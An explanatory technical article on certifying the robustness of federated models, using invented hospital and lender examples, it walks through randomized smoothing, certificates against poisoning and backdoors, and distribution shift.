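# Certifying the robustness of models trained across hospitals, banks and other separate data holders

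## What is certified, and why separate data make it harder

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that remain with several owners, who exchange model updates instead of records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for models that learn from data on mobile phones. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method. Privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict or forbid pooling health records, especially across borders, as Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*. A silo is an institution that holds data it does not share. The coordinating server collects the silos' updates, combines them and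 returns the new model.

A hospital that relies on a model trained across separate data holders needs to know how the model's answers will change when conditions change. A certificate is a proved statement that a prediction or performance figure holds for every change within a stated limit, under stated assumptions. The proof depends on facts about the model, its training and its test data, and in a federation no single party has all of them.

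### One round of training

In an invented example, twelve hospitals want a classifier that marks each chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. Together they hold 240,000 labelled images, split 60,000, 40,000, 30,000, 24,000, 20,000, 16,000, 14,000, 12,000, 9,000, 7,000, 5,000 and 3,000, so the three largest hold more than half. Their scanners come from different manufacturers, and two of the smaller hospitals take most of their images at the bedside with portable machines. Pneumonia appears in 3% of the images at a hospital that sees mainly outpatients and in 18% at a referral centre.

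McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, trains the classifier in rounds. The server sends the current model to all twelve hospitals. Each hospital runs the usual training procedure, gradient descent, for one or more passes over its own images and returns the altered model. The server then averages the twelve models, number by number, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of the images:

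w(new) = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n₁₂/n)·w₁₂

Here w₁ is the list of model parameters that hospital 1 returns, n₁ is the number of its images and n is the total. The largest hospital has a weight of 25% and the smallest 1.25%. The server sends out the average and the next round begins.

These weights are used because, if every hospital takes one gradient step over all its images, the weighted average equals one step of ordinary training on the pooled 240,000 images. This equality no longer holds when hospitals take several local steps, but they communicate far less often. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the one-step version. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting network performed badly. When the two had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training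 set than either network alone. This is why all hospitals start each round from the same model. The method does not require the silos to have similar data, but when their data differ, one silo's error can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the error over all of them.

In finance, a consortium of lenders might train a model to predict whether a borrower will default. *FSL-BDP* (2026), a paper on federated credit models, ranks the probability of default above the other standard credit-risk measures for its influence on loan approvals and portfolio monitoring. One lender may serve salaried homebuyers, while another serves first-time borrowers with no credit history. Lenders also wait longer than hospitals for correct labels, because a loan may take years to default, while a radiologist can label an X-ray within days.

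### Federations that exist

Zhang and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 5% of healthcare studies of federated learning involved real deployment. They installed their own platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and the access controls worked there. But they tested how well the resulting models predict in a simulated federation, using 54,446 blood samples from 25 centres of an existing study.

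The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) began with a pilot involving a university in Oregon and a children's hospital in Philadelphia, according to its *Federated Learning*. In 2025, NCI and three cancer centres tested the network's connections. In 2026, NCI is funding four centres to jointly adapt a medical language model to match patients to clinical trials. The network's members were still drafting their bylaws. A separate group of four, the Cancer AI Alliance, which includes Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering, launched its own platform in October 2025. Its first projects use data from over a million patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2025).

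In finance, the best-known case is still an experiment. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a set of trials with 13 financial institutions. One trial used federated learning to find anomalous transactions, and the federated model caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. All ten million transactions were artificial, and Swift announced a later phase with real ones. The gain is plausible, since each bank sees only some kinds of fraud. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) gives the same explanation for a similar improvement, though it also used synthetic data, with five simulated institutions of equal size.

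### Why surviving attacks proves little

Swift's figure covers known frauds. Much robustness testing works the same way. Engineers collect the attacks they know about, run them against the model and count how many succeed.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 X-rays correctly, and a search program then tries to flip each answer by altering the pixels within a permitted limit. If it succeeds on 150, the classifier is robust on at most 850. The engineers know only that this program found no way to flip those 850 answers in the time they gave it. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if each may go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, the number of possible versions has nearly 24,000 digits, far too many to test. Search programs instead follow the model's gradient, the direction in which its answer changes fastest. Where the gradient is flat or misleading, they can stall and miss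 a nearby image that the model would misread. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) recounts how researchers proposed defences and others devised attacks to break them.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the same unknown number. If a proof covers every permitted change to 600 of the 1,000 images, the classifier is robust on at least 600, so the true figure is between 600 and 850. The other 250 images survived the attack but have no certificate, and neither result shows whether the classifier is robust on them.

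Two measures express the result. The certified radius of an image is the largest change, in a stated measure of size, under which the prediction provably stays the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a chosen value. It counts only correct predictions because a classifier that labels every image "no pneumonia" is useless, even though each of its predictions has an unlimited radius.

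Some certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. Alfarra and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. They estimated the majority from a sample of 100,000 copies, so a misleading sample could produce a wrong certificate. They set the probability of this failure at 0.001 per image, which allows for an average of up to 0.5 wrong certificates over the 500 images on which they tested each participant.

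### Three things that can change

The first kind of change a certificate can cover is a change to the input at the moment of use, such as scanner noise, file compression or tampering. Such a certificate might read: "The answer for this X-ray stays the same under every change to its pixels with a total size of at most 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.001." It covers only the stated kind of change. Alfarra and colleagues had to certify rotations separately from changes in pixel brightness, because a tilt of a few degrees is barely visible but changes thousands of pixel values.

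Attackers can also target training. Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* that a compromised hospital can influence the shared model by manipulating its local data or interfering with the training it runs on them. They consider a malicious insider at an academic medical centre improbable and worry more about federations with external partners. Both kinds of attack are forms of poisoning. A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, such as a small mark in a corner of the image. A certificate against poisoning might read: "The answer for this X-ray would be the same whatever any two of the twelve hospitals had sent during training." Such a certificate compares the finished model with models that nobody ever trained, so its proof has to cover the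 whole training procedure, not just the final parameters.

The population can shift even when every image is genuine and every participant is honest. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10% of clear images at every hospital. Then 66% of its flags are correct at the referral centre, where 18% of images show pneumonia, but only 22% are correct at the outpatient hospital, where 3% do. The detection rate may also fall at a thirteenth hospital with different scanners. A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it meets in use. A certificate for distribution shift covers performance over many patients. It might read, "With 95% confidence, the classifier detects at least 85% of pneumonias at any hospital whose patients and images differ from the federation's by no more than a stated distance."

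Each of these certificates covers a different kind of change, so none can replace another. For the lenders, these changes are an applicant who overstates an income, a member that trains on doctored repayment records, and a recession. A proof that a small change in income would not alter a decision has no bearing on how many borrowers default when unemployment doubles.

### What separation takes away

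If the twelve hospitals could pool their images, one team would draw a common test set, check its labels by one standard and score every version of the model on it. In the federation, each hospital tests the model on its own images and sends in a score. One hospital may label an image as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentions it, and another only if a later scan confirmed it. Standardized data annotations are one of the aims of NCI's network. Averages can also hide a failure. If accuracy at the smallest hospital drops from 92% to 60%, the average weighted by number of images falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

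The team with the pooled data could also check the training records for duplicates, wrong labels or suspicious marks. The server receives only updates, which are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the training images were sound. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, the server can't even inspect individual updates.

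Separate data also make it harder to confirm what a hospital reports. The averaging formula uses image counts that the hospitals supply themselves. If the smallest hospital claims 60,000 images instead of 3,000, its weight rises from 1.25% to about 20%. It could also report the true count but multiply the difference between its model and the server's by 80, which cancels its weight of 1/80 and moves the average as far as if it were the only participant. The plain average has no defence against either. Authentication and signed logs can establish who sent an update and when, but not whether it came from real patients. Even authentication is rare. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier review, 87 of 89 federated methods for healthcare did not authenticate the participating machines.

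Splitting the data does not by itself ruin robustness. Alfarra and colleagues divided a standard set of small photographs among 4, 10 or 20 participants and measured certified accuracy against rotation. With 4 participants, each had enough data to do well alone, but with 10 or 20, federated averaging improved certified robustness by more than 20% over training alone and narrowed the gap between the best and worst participants. However, they split the photographs at random, so every participant had the same mixture, and all the participants followed the rules. Real hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, and nobody can see whether they follow the rules. These two problems make certification harder much more than the averaging does.

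### Twelve hospitals are not ten thousand phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes federations of organisations, which typically have 2 to 100 members, from federations of devices, which can have up to ten billion. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still gives the same range for organisations. The smaller federations have an easier task in some respects. The server can identify each hospital, and nearly all the hospitals are available in every round. A phone probably takes part only once, without an identifier, and 5% or more of the phones drop out in any round. Twelve hospitals can also sign a contract, keep records of one another's conduct and send in an auditor.

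Robustness is easier to certify with many participants, because each has less influence on the result. With equal weights, one hospital in twelve contributes 8.3% of the average, compared with 0.01% for one phone in ten thousand. A method that masks or limits a participant's influence by adding noise needs noise in proportion to that influence, so the hospitals need about 800 times as much, which reduces accuracy. Voting is also more fragile with few participants. If each hospital trained its own model and the majority decided, a vote of 7 to 5 would become a tie as soon as one hospital switched sides. With ten thousand participants divided in the same ratio, 833 would have to switch to produce a tie.

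The hardest limit concerns hospitals outside the federation. If the twelve hospitals and a thirteenth are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the worst result, so the chance that the newcomer does worse than all the others is 1 in 13, about 8%. Without further assumptions, the lowest performance among the twelve is therefore a lower bound for the next hospital with at most 92% confidence. Reaching 95% takes nineteen hospitals. Another million X-rays from the same twelve would make the estimate for each of them more precise but would not raise this confidence, because the 240,000 images amount to only twelve observations of hospitals. Lenders may provide even fewer independent observations, since a recession affects all of them in the same year.

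## Deciding what the certificate must claim

Before anyone computes a certified radius, the twelve hospitals must agree on the exact statement they want to prove. "The classifier is robust to noise" doesn't specify how much noise, whose images or which version of the model. The template below has a field for each of these, filled in with invented entries for the X-ray classifier and the lenders' model of default.

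| Field | X-ray classifier | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 200, with its resizing and contrast software | Version 7, with its column scaling and approval threshold |
| What may change | Pixel values of the X-ray under examination | Income and monthly expenses on the application form |
| By how much, in what unit | Total size up to 0.5, with pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) | True income as low as 90% of stated income; true expenses up to €200 a month above stated expenses |
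| What stays fixed | Training data, orientation of the image | Training data, date of birth, age of accounts, repayment history |
| Who changes it | An intruder who retouches images in the archive | The applicant |
| One prediction or an average | Average: share of test images read correctly and certified | One prediction: the approval of this application |
| Failure probability | 0.001 for the whole test set | 0.001 for each application |
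| Population tested | 1,200 X-rays of adults from the first half of 2026, 100 per hospital | 2,000 applications from 2025, to show how often a certificate is obtainable |
| Void if | Anyone retrains or fine-tunes the model or changes the software | Anyone retrains the model, rescales a column or moves the threshold |

For the classifier, the finished claim might be, "Version 200 correctly classifies at least 936 of the 1,200 test images under every change to the pixels of total size at most 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.001." For one loan, it might be, "Version 7 would still approve this application if the applicant earned as little as 90% of the stated income and spent up to €200 a month more than stated."

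The 936 images could include none from two of the hospitals, so the hospitals may want a minimum for each site as well. The claim also needs to specify whether the failure probability applies to each image or to all 1,200 together. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate among the 1,200 to no more than 0.001, the engineers can divide 0.001 by 1,200 and certify each image with a failure probability of about 0.0000008.

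Averages need more care when the claim concerns training data. An attacker who tampers with inputs can alter every X-ray differently, but one who poisons the training data has to choose a single corruption for all of them, because they all go through the same trained model. Suppose one set of doctored records would flip the answer for image A and another would flip the answer for image B, but no permitted set would flip both. Neither image can be certified on its own, yet at least one of the two answers will always stay the same. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) uses this fact by certifying test cases in groups. On handwritten digits, with up to 1,000 poisoned training records, the grouping improved certified accuracy by 15.1%.

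### Changes to an image

The template's limit of 0.5 covers light retouching of a small area but not ordinary scanner noise. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a single pixel may move by half the range from black to white if no other pixel changes. If all 50,176 pixels move equally, each may move by only 0.0022, about half a grey level. Brightening the whole image by one grey level has a size of 0.88, and random scanner noise of about two grey levels per pixel has a size of about 1.8. Hospitals that worry about noise should measure it before they choose the limit.

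Rotation needs a separate limit in degrees, which the hospitals can set by measuring the tilt in a sample of their images. The two hospitals with portable machines will probably need a wider limit. Exposure and contrast settings change all the pixels together, so a simple formula can describe them: new value = a × old value + b. A claim might allow values of a from 0.9 to 1.1 and values of b from −10 to +10 grey levels. Manufacturers also sharpen edges and suppress noise in ways that no short formula captures, and these differences fit better in a claim about performance on a different population.

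Any limit on how much an image can change should be low enough that a radiologist would still give the same reading at that limit. A certificate requires the model's answer to stay constant up to the limit, which is wrong for an image so overexposed that the shadow on the lung has disappeared.

Deliberate tampering also belongs on the list. *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026) describes simulated attacks on federated models that connect medical images with text. Small changes to the images made the models perform substantially worse, and existing defences helped but didn't remove the weakness. These simulations don't indicate how often a real hospital will face such an attack.

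### Changes to a table

A loan application is a row in a table, and each column has its own rules. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists self-reported income, repayment amounts and merchant categories among the entries that attackers can often alter, and treats date of birth and account age as fixed. Columns also depend on one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of total debt, which must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Similarly, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) requires that the number of open accounts not exceed the total number of accounts. A certificate that ignores such rules is still valid, but some applications will go uncertified only because an impossible row would change the model's decision.

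Which columns can change depends on who changes them. An applicant can't alter a date of birth that the lender checks against a passport, but a clerk can mistype it. In a patient table, a misplaced decimal point turns a creatinine level of 1.1 into 11. Some patients with kidney failure have that value, so a range check may not catch the error. A set of changes designed for applicants who misstate their income by a few per cent would not include an error of this size.

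Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked models trained on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and altered only columns that an applicant can change. Models trained to resist one attack became much more robust to that and other gradient-based attacks, but gained little against a cruder corruption of the values. A claim should therefore name the permitted changes rather than the attack that the model survived. These attacks were also simulations, so a lender still has to use its own records to set the limit on changes to income, for instance by comparing stated incomes with payslips.

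If one distance measures all these changes, as for pixels, the changes a certificate covers depend on how the table encodes the data. Suppose the table records income in euros and employment as 1 or 0. Losing a job is then as large a change as losing one euro of income. If the lender switches to thousands of euros, the same job loss equals €1,000, and if it divides income by its standard deviation, perhaps €20,000. A radius of 1 therefore permits different changes to the same borrower in each table. Numbering the categories creates a similar problem. If tenant is 1, owner is 2 and lodger is 3, a tenant is twice as far from a lodger as from an owner only because of the arbitrary numbering.

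*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes measuring each change to the data by its cost to the attacker, for instance in money. This works for any type of column, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The defender needs only lower bounds on the true costs. The measure suits fraud better than clerical error, because a typing mistake costs the clerk nothing.

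Another option is to set separate limits on changes to numbers and to categories. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, using census records with the numerical columns rescaled to a common spread. With all categories fixed, they could certify over 30% of the test cases for numerical changes up to 1.9. When two categories could also change, they could certify none for numerical changes beyond 0.75.

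Some changes to an input should change the model's decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a loan applicant who goes from employed to unemployed should probably expect a rejection. If a lender certified that an approval survives any change to the employment column, it would prove that the model ignores employment for that applicant. A lender that wants employment to count has to verify the applicant's employment status and list it as fixed in the certificate.

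### Features, records and institutions

The changes so far affect features, the values within one image or row. An attacker who reaches the training data can also replace whole records, and in a federation a whole institution can misbehave. A limit on changes at one of these levels does not imply the same limit at another.

A certificate that holds when an attacker replaces any 100 of the 240,000 training images does not cover a software update that brightens every image by one grey level, because the update alters all 240,000. A certificate for tiny changes to every image would cover a small enough update, but it would not cover one fabricated X-ray. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) shows this difference in a comparison of two methods. Its own method allows a tiny change to every feature of every record, while an older method, BagFlip, allows large changes to a few features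 or labels. Each method did well only on the kind of change it allows.

A certificate for 100 altered records is also far too small to cover a corrupt hospital, since even the smallest holds 3,000. Raising the number to 3,000 would not be enough, because the certificate would still assume that the hospital runs the agreed training on its images. A corrupt hospital can send an update that no set of images would have produced. A certificate against any one corrupt hospital covers all 60,000 images at the largest, but it does not cover two altered images at different hospitals, which could occur if one patient has the same wrong diagnosis on file at both.

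Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on how many training records the attacker may replace, how far the features of each replaced record may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. These limits define a region of permitted combinations instead of a single radius. On handwritten digits, capping the change to each record at a total size of 1 let them certify against substantially more poisoned records than with no cap, but a cap of 2 gave almost no advantage.

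### Why two certificates do not make a joint one

A model trained on data D gives the answer f(D, x) for image x. An input certificate proves that f(D, x′) = f(D, x) for every permitted image x′. A poisoning certificate proves that f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every permitted data set D′. Neither covers the case where both the image and the data set have changed. A joint certificate must prove that f(D′, x′) = f(D, x) for every permitted pair of D′ and x′.

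A backdoor exploits this gap. Suppose the engineers certify a pilot version trained on sound data, and the hospitals then train the version for use, to which one hospital contributes doctored images. The backdoor mark is a square of 5 by 5 pixels, each brighter by a tenth of the full range, so its total size is exactly 0.5. For one patient with pneumonia, the answers could be:

| Training data | Plain image | Marked image |
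|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Doctored | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |

The input certificate covers the top row and the poisoning certificate covers the left column. Both are correct, but the version in use still gets the marked image wrong. A new input certificate for that version could not have reached 0.5 for this patient, because the mark flips the answer. This is why a certificate has to specify the model version it covers. A joint certificate for the pilot would have ruled out the failure in advance, provided the doctored data stayed within its limit.

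The two certificates often describe different predictors. Randomized smoothing of inputs uses a single trained model, while many defences against poisoning take a majority vote over many models. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for numerical and categorical features similarly cannot simply be combined, because a change can stay within both limits and still alter the prediction.

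An input certificate describes whatever model the training produced, including a poisoned one. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) cut the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30% by making imperceptible changes to training images while leaving the labels correct. The smaller certificates were still valid for the poisoned model, but a hospital could not have learned from them alone that its protection had shrunk.

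Several methods certify both kinds of change at once. *RAB* (2020) adds noise to both the training set and the test input, and with the training noise set to zero it reduces to an ordinary input certificate. Lorenz and colleagues avoid random sampling by computing the range in which each model parameter could end up if the training values changed within the allowed limit. They then pass the altered image through that range of models. The proof has no failure probability and needs only one training run, but the ranges widen with every training step. When they trained a model from scratch to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, they could certify 60% of the test images, where guessing would get about half right. Each pixel could change by only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a fortieth of a grey level.

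Rose and Oprea certify against much stronger attacks. On the same two digits, their certified accuracy stayed above 45% when an attacker could alter 2% of the training images and the test image, each by a total size of up to 1. *RAB* certified almost nothing beyond 0.5%. In the hospitals' federation, 2% would be 4,800 images, more than the smallest hospital holds. However, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for their digit experiments and 1,000 for small photographs. If one federated training run took the hospitals a day, 1,000 runs in sequence would take almost three years. All three methods certify only against limited changes to data, so none of them covers a hospital that sends an arbitrary update.

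### Events that void a claim

An input certificate applies to only one set of parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, even on the same images if the random starting point differs, so the engineers have to certify the model again. A poisoning certificate covers the training procedure, so it can still hold after retraining if the procedure stays the same and the new data are within the limit. Local fine-tuning, where a hospital trains the shared model further on its own images, creates a new model without a certificate, so if all twelve hospitals do it, none of the models in use is certified.

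A changed preprocessing step is easier to miss because the parameters stay the same. Suppose new software stretches the contrast so that differences between pixels double. A change of 0.3 in the scanner's file then reaches the classifier as 0.6, above the limit of 0.5. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) requires a proved bound on how much any step before the smoothing noise can amplify a change.

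They also examine systems that discard some of the noisy copies before counting votes. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one answer wins 90% of the rest, that answer has only 9% of all the copies. Putting 90% into the usual formula can then give too large a radius. In one of their examples, the formula gives 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Adding such a filter can therefore invalidate a certificate even if the model stays the same.

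If a hospital leaves and the others keep the old model, certificates for individual images still hold, but the average over twelve hospitals no longer describes the eleven that remain. The departed hospital's images still influence the model, so any poisoning claim must still count them. If the others retrain, or a new hospital joins the training, a certificate like Rose and Oprea's does not carry over, because it covers replaced records but not deleted or added ones. A hospital that only adopts the finished model can certify its own images one by one, but the figure of 936 out of 1,200 includes none of its patients.

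If two of the lenders merge, a certificate that protects against any one dishonest member can stop being valid. A single dishonest management could then control both lenders' updates, and the certificate covers only one lender's.

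## Certifying predictions against altered inputs

The claim about Version 200 of the X-ray classifier covers every change of total size up to 0.5. Randomized smoothing can prove such a claim, but for a new classifier built from the one the hospitals trained. This smoothed classifier runs the trained network, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of each X-ray and returns the majority answer. A small change to the X-ray barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a small share of the answers.

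### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, meaning the computer draws a separate random number for each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy "pneumonia". Suppose σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, and an attacker then makes a change of size r to the X-ray. The proof must show how far p can fall.

That depends on which noisy copies the base classifier misreads, and nobody knows this for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore worked out the worst arrangement that is consistent with p. When the cloud of copies moves, the copies furthest along in that direction become more likely by the largest factor, so the worst base classifier makes all its errors there. Its errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right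 angles to the attacker's change. If 99% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the X-ray, a distance of 0.58. The 2.33 is Φ⁻¹(0.99), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. After a change of size r towards the boundary, the share of copies on the near side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

For a change of 0.5 this is about 63%, so "pneumonia" still wins. At 0.58 the altered X-ray lies on the boundary and the vote is a tie. The certified radius is therefore

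R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This formula assumes nothing about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p alone, because for some base classifiers a change just beyond R flips the answer. With more than two possible answers, engineers can certify a slightly larger radius if they also estimate the runner-up's share of the votes.

A radius of 0.58 is enough for the hospitals' limit of 0.5, but a change of that size spread evenly over a 224-by-224 X-ray alters each pixel by only about 0.0026, or two thirds of a grey level. The noise used to produce this certificate is much larger. It has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels and a total size of about 56, and it may hide a faint shadow on the lung.

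A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the base classifier misclassify more of the noisy copies, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of the test images correctly with σ at 0.25 and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ at 1, they classified 44% correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3. Larger images tolerate more noise because the eye or the network can average over neighbouring pixels that show the same object. Shrinking X-rays to save computing time therefore reduces the noise they can tolerate.

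### The price of sampling

Engineers can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it. Using Cohen and colleagues' procedure, they first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the majority answer, then classify 100,000 new copies to count the votes for that answer. Using new copies keeps chance results in the first 100 from inflating the count. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound, which has a probability of at most 0.001 of exceeding the true p, and put it into the formula. If the network classifies 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as pneumonia, the lower bound is 0.990 and the radius is 0.58. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

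Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. If all n copies get the same answer and the failure probability is α, the lower bound is α to the power 1/n. With α at 0.001, this limits the radius as follows:

| Copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Largest radius if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
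| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take 24 million copies, so hospitals that need a much larger radius have to raise σ instead. If they make the failure probability stricter by dividing 0.001 among all 1,200 test images, the limit at 100,000 copies only falls from 3.81σ to 3.63σ.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card. At that speed, the 1,200 X-rays would take 37 hours on one card, or about three hours if each hospital certified its own 100. Predicting a label from 100 copies without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can increase the abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is close, because the certificate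 rules out a different answer there but not an abstention.

The hospital has to keep running the smoothed classifier in daily use. If it instead runs the base classifier once per patient to save time, the smoothed classifier's certificate doesn't cover the answers its doctors see.

### Running it across twelve hospitals

The hospitals first agree on σ, the pixel scale and the step at which they add the noise. If one hospital stores its pixels from 0 to 255 and adds noise of 0.25 without rescaling, its noise is a quarter of a grey level, and it effectively trains on clean images. They choose σ based on the radius they want. For a radius of 0.5, p must be at least 0.977 if σ is 0.25, but only 0.841 if σ is 0.5. They can run a pilot on images outside the test set to see which value of p is easier to reach.

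During training, each hospital adds fresh noise to an image every time the training procedure uses it. A base classifier trained without this noise misclassifies most noisy X-rays. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With σ at 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 41.4% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5 when the network had trained with noise, and 0.8% when it had not.

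The server averages the returned models as usual. Alfarra and colleagues chose this simple form of training partly because it works with secure aggregation and differential privacy. Averaging the models' parameters does not average their radii. Two hospitals' models may each have a p of 0.99 for an X-ray while the averaged model has a much lower p, so the final model itself has to be certified.

Each hospital then certifies the final model on its own X-rays. It needs only the parameters and the agreed σ, so no image leaves the hospital and the server isn't involved. A hospital that skipped the noise during training can shrink everyone's radii, but the other hospitals' certificates remain valid because the formula holds for any base classifier. Combining the twelve hospitals' results into one figure requires further care.

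### What the federated experiments tested

Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues (2021) believed their paper, *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, was the first on certified robustness in federated learning. They simulated 1,000 devices, each with 500 CIFAR-10 images, and a tenth of the devices took part in each of 150 training rounds. Each participating device searched for small changes to its images that would mislead its smoothed classifier, added noise to the altered images and trained on them. The server averaged the devices' models, weighted by how much data each device had. Certification used the same noise level, σ, as training.

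The certified accuracy was slightly below that of a model trained on pooled data. When Chen and colleagues left out the smoothing during training, certified accuracy was poor, even if the devices still trained on misleading photographs. To make the devices differ, they also drew half of each device's photographs from one class, and found no effect on certified accuracy.

Neither result transfers directly to hospitals. The devices held 500,000 samples in total, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so many devices must have held the same ones. Hospitals rarely share patients to that extent. The devices also differed only in how often each class occurred. This corresponds to hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, but not to hospitals with different scanners, whose images would look different.

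Alfarra and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. They split the data at random, so their results don't show whether the gain from federated averaging would remain when the data differ between holders, as they do in practice.

Fine-tuning is useful when hospitals want robustness to different kinds of change. In experiments, ten participants trained a shared model without noise, and each then trained it further on its own data, adding the kind of change it cared about. This greatly improved certified robustness to pixel changes, rotations and shifts. At low noise levels, the fine-tuned models were more robust than models that participants had trained alone with noise from the start, and they took far less computing. At high noise levels, the advantage disappeared with ten participants but was significant with 100. Fine-tuning made little difference when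 the shared model had already been trained with the relevant changes.

A further test used a penalty to keep each local model close to the shared average. As the penalty was relaxed and the local models drifted, their robustness declined. A hospital that fine-tunes the shared model for its portable machines therefore has a reason to keep its version close to the original, and still has to certify the result as a new version.

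### Rotations and shifts

To certify rotations, Alfarra and colleagues used an existing extension of smoothing, DeformRS, which turns each copy by a random angle instead of adding noise to its pixels. If the angles are spread evenly between −σ and +σ degrees, the radius in degrees is

R = σ × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of votes for the top answer and the runner-up. With angles between −10 and +10 degrees and a vote of 95% to 5%, the certificate covers tilts of up to 9 degrees. The proof is simpler than for pixels. Tilting the X-ray by r degrees moves the range of angles by r, so a share r/2σ of the old angles drops out and an equal share of new ones comes in. At worst, every lost vote was for the top answer and every new one is for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by r/σ.

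Certificates for sideways and vertical shifts work similarly, with two random numbers per copy. Because the noise affects one or two quantities instead of 50,176, these certificates can cover plainly visible changes.

The calculation treats a tilt of 3 degrees followed by one of 2 as a single tilt of 5. This is not quite true of digital images, because software estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones at each tilt, which blurs the image slightly. If someone has already straightened an X-ray with other software before the hospital receives it, the hospital needs an extra allowance for this error.

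### A different noise level for each image

Heavy noise hides a faint pneumonia but leaves a large one visible, so the σ that gives the largest radius can differ between X-rays. Trying several values of σ on each X-ray and reporting the largest radius can invalidate the certificate, because the classifier might use a different σ on an altered version of the same X-ray, and the certificate doesn't cover the vote at that σ.

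*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ may vary between images as long as it is constant within the certified radius. The proof derives the formula in another way, from the fact that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of change to the image. With σ at 0.25, that limit is 4 per unit, so the image must change by at least 0.58 to bring Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.33 to 0, where the vote is tied. This argument uses only the values of σ between the original image and the altered one.

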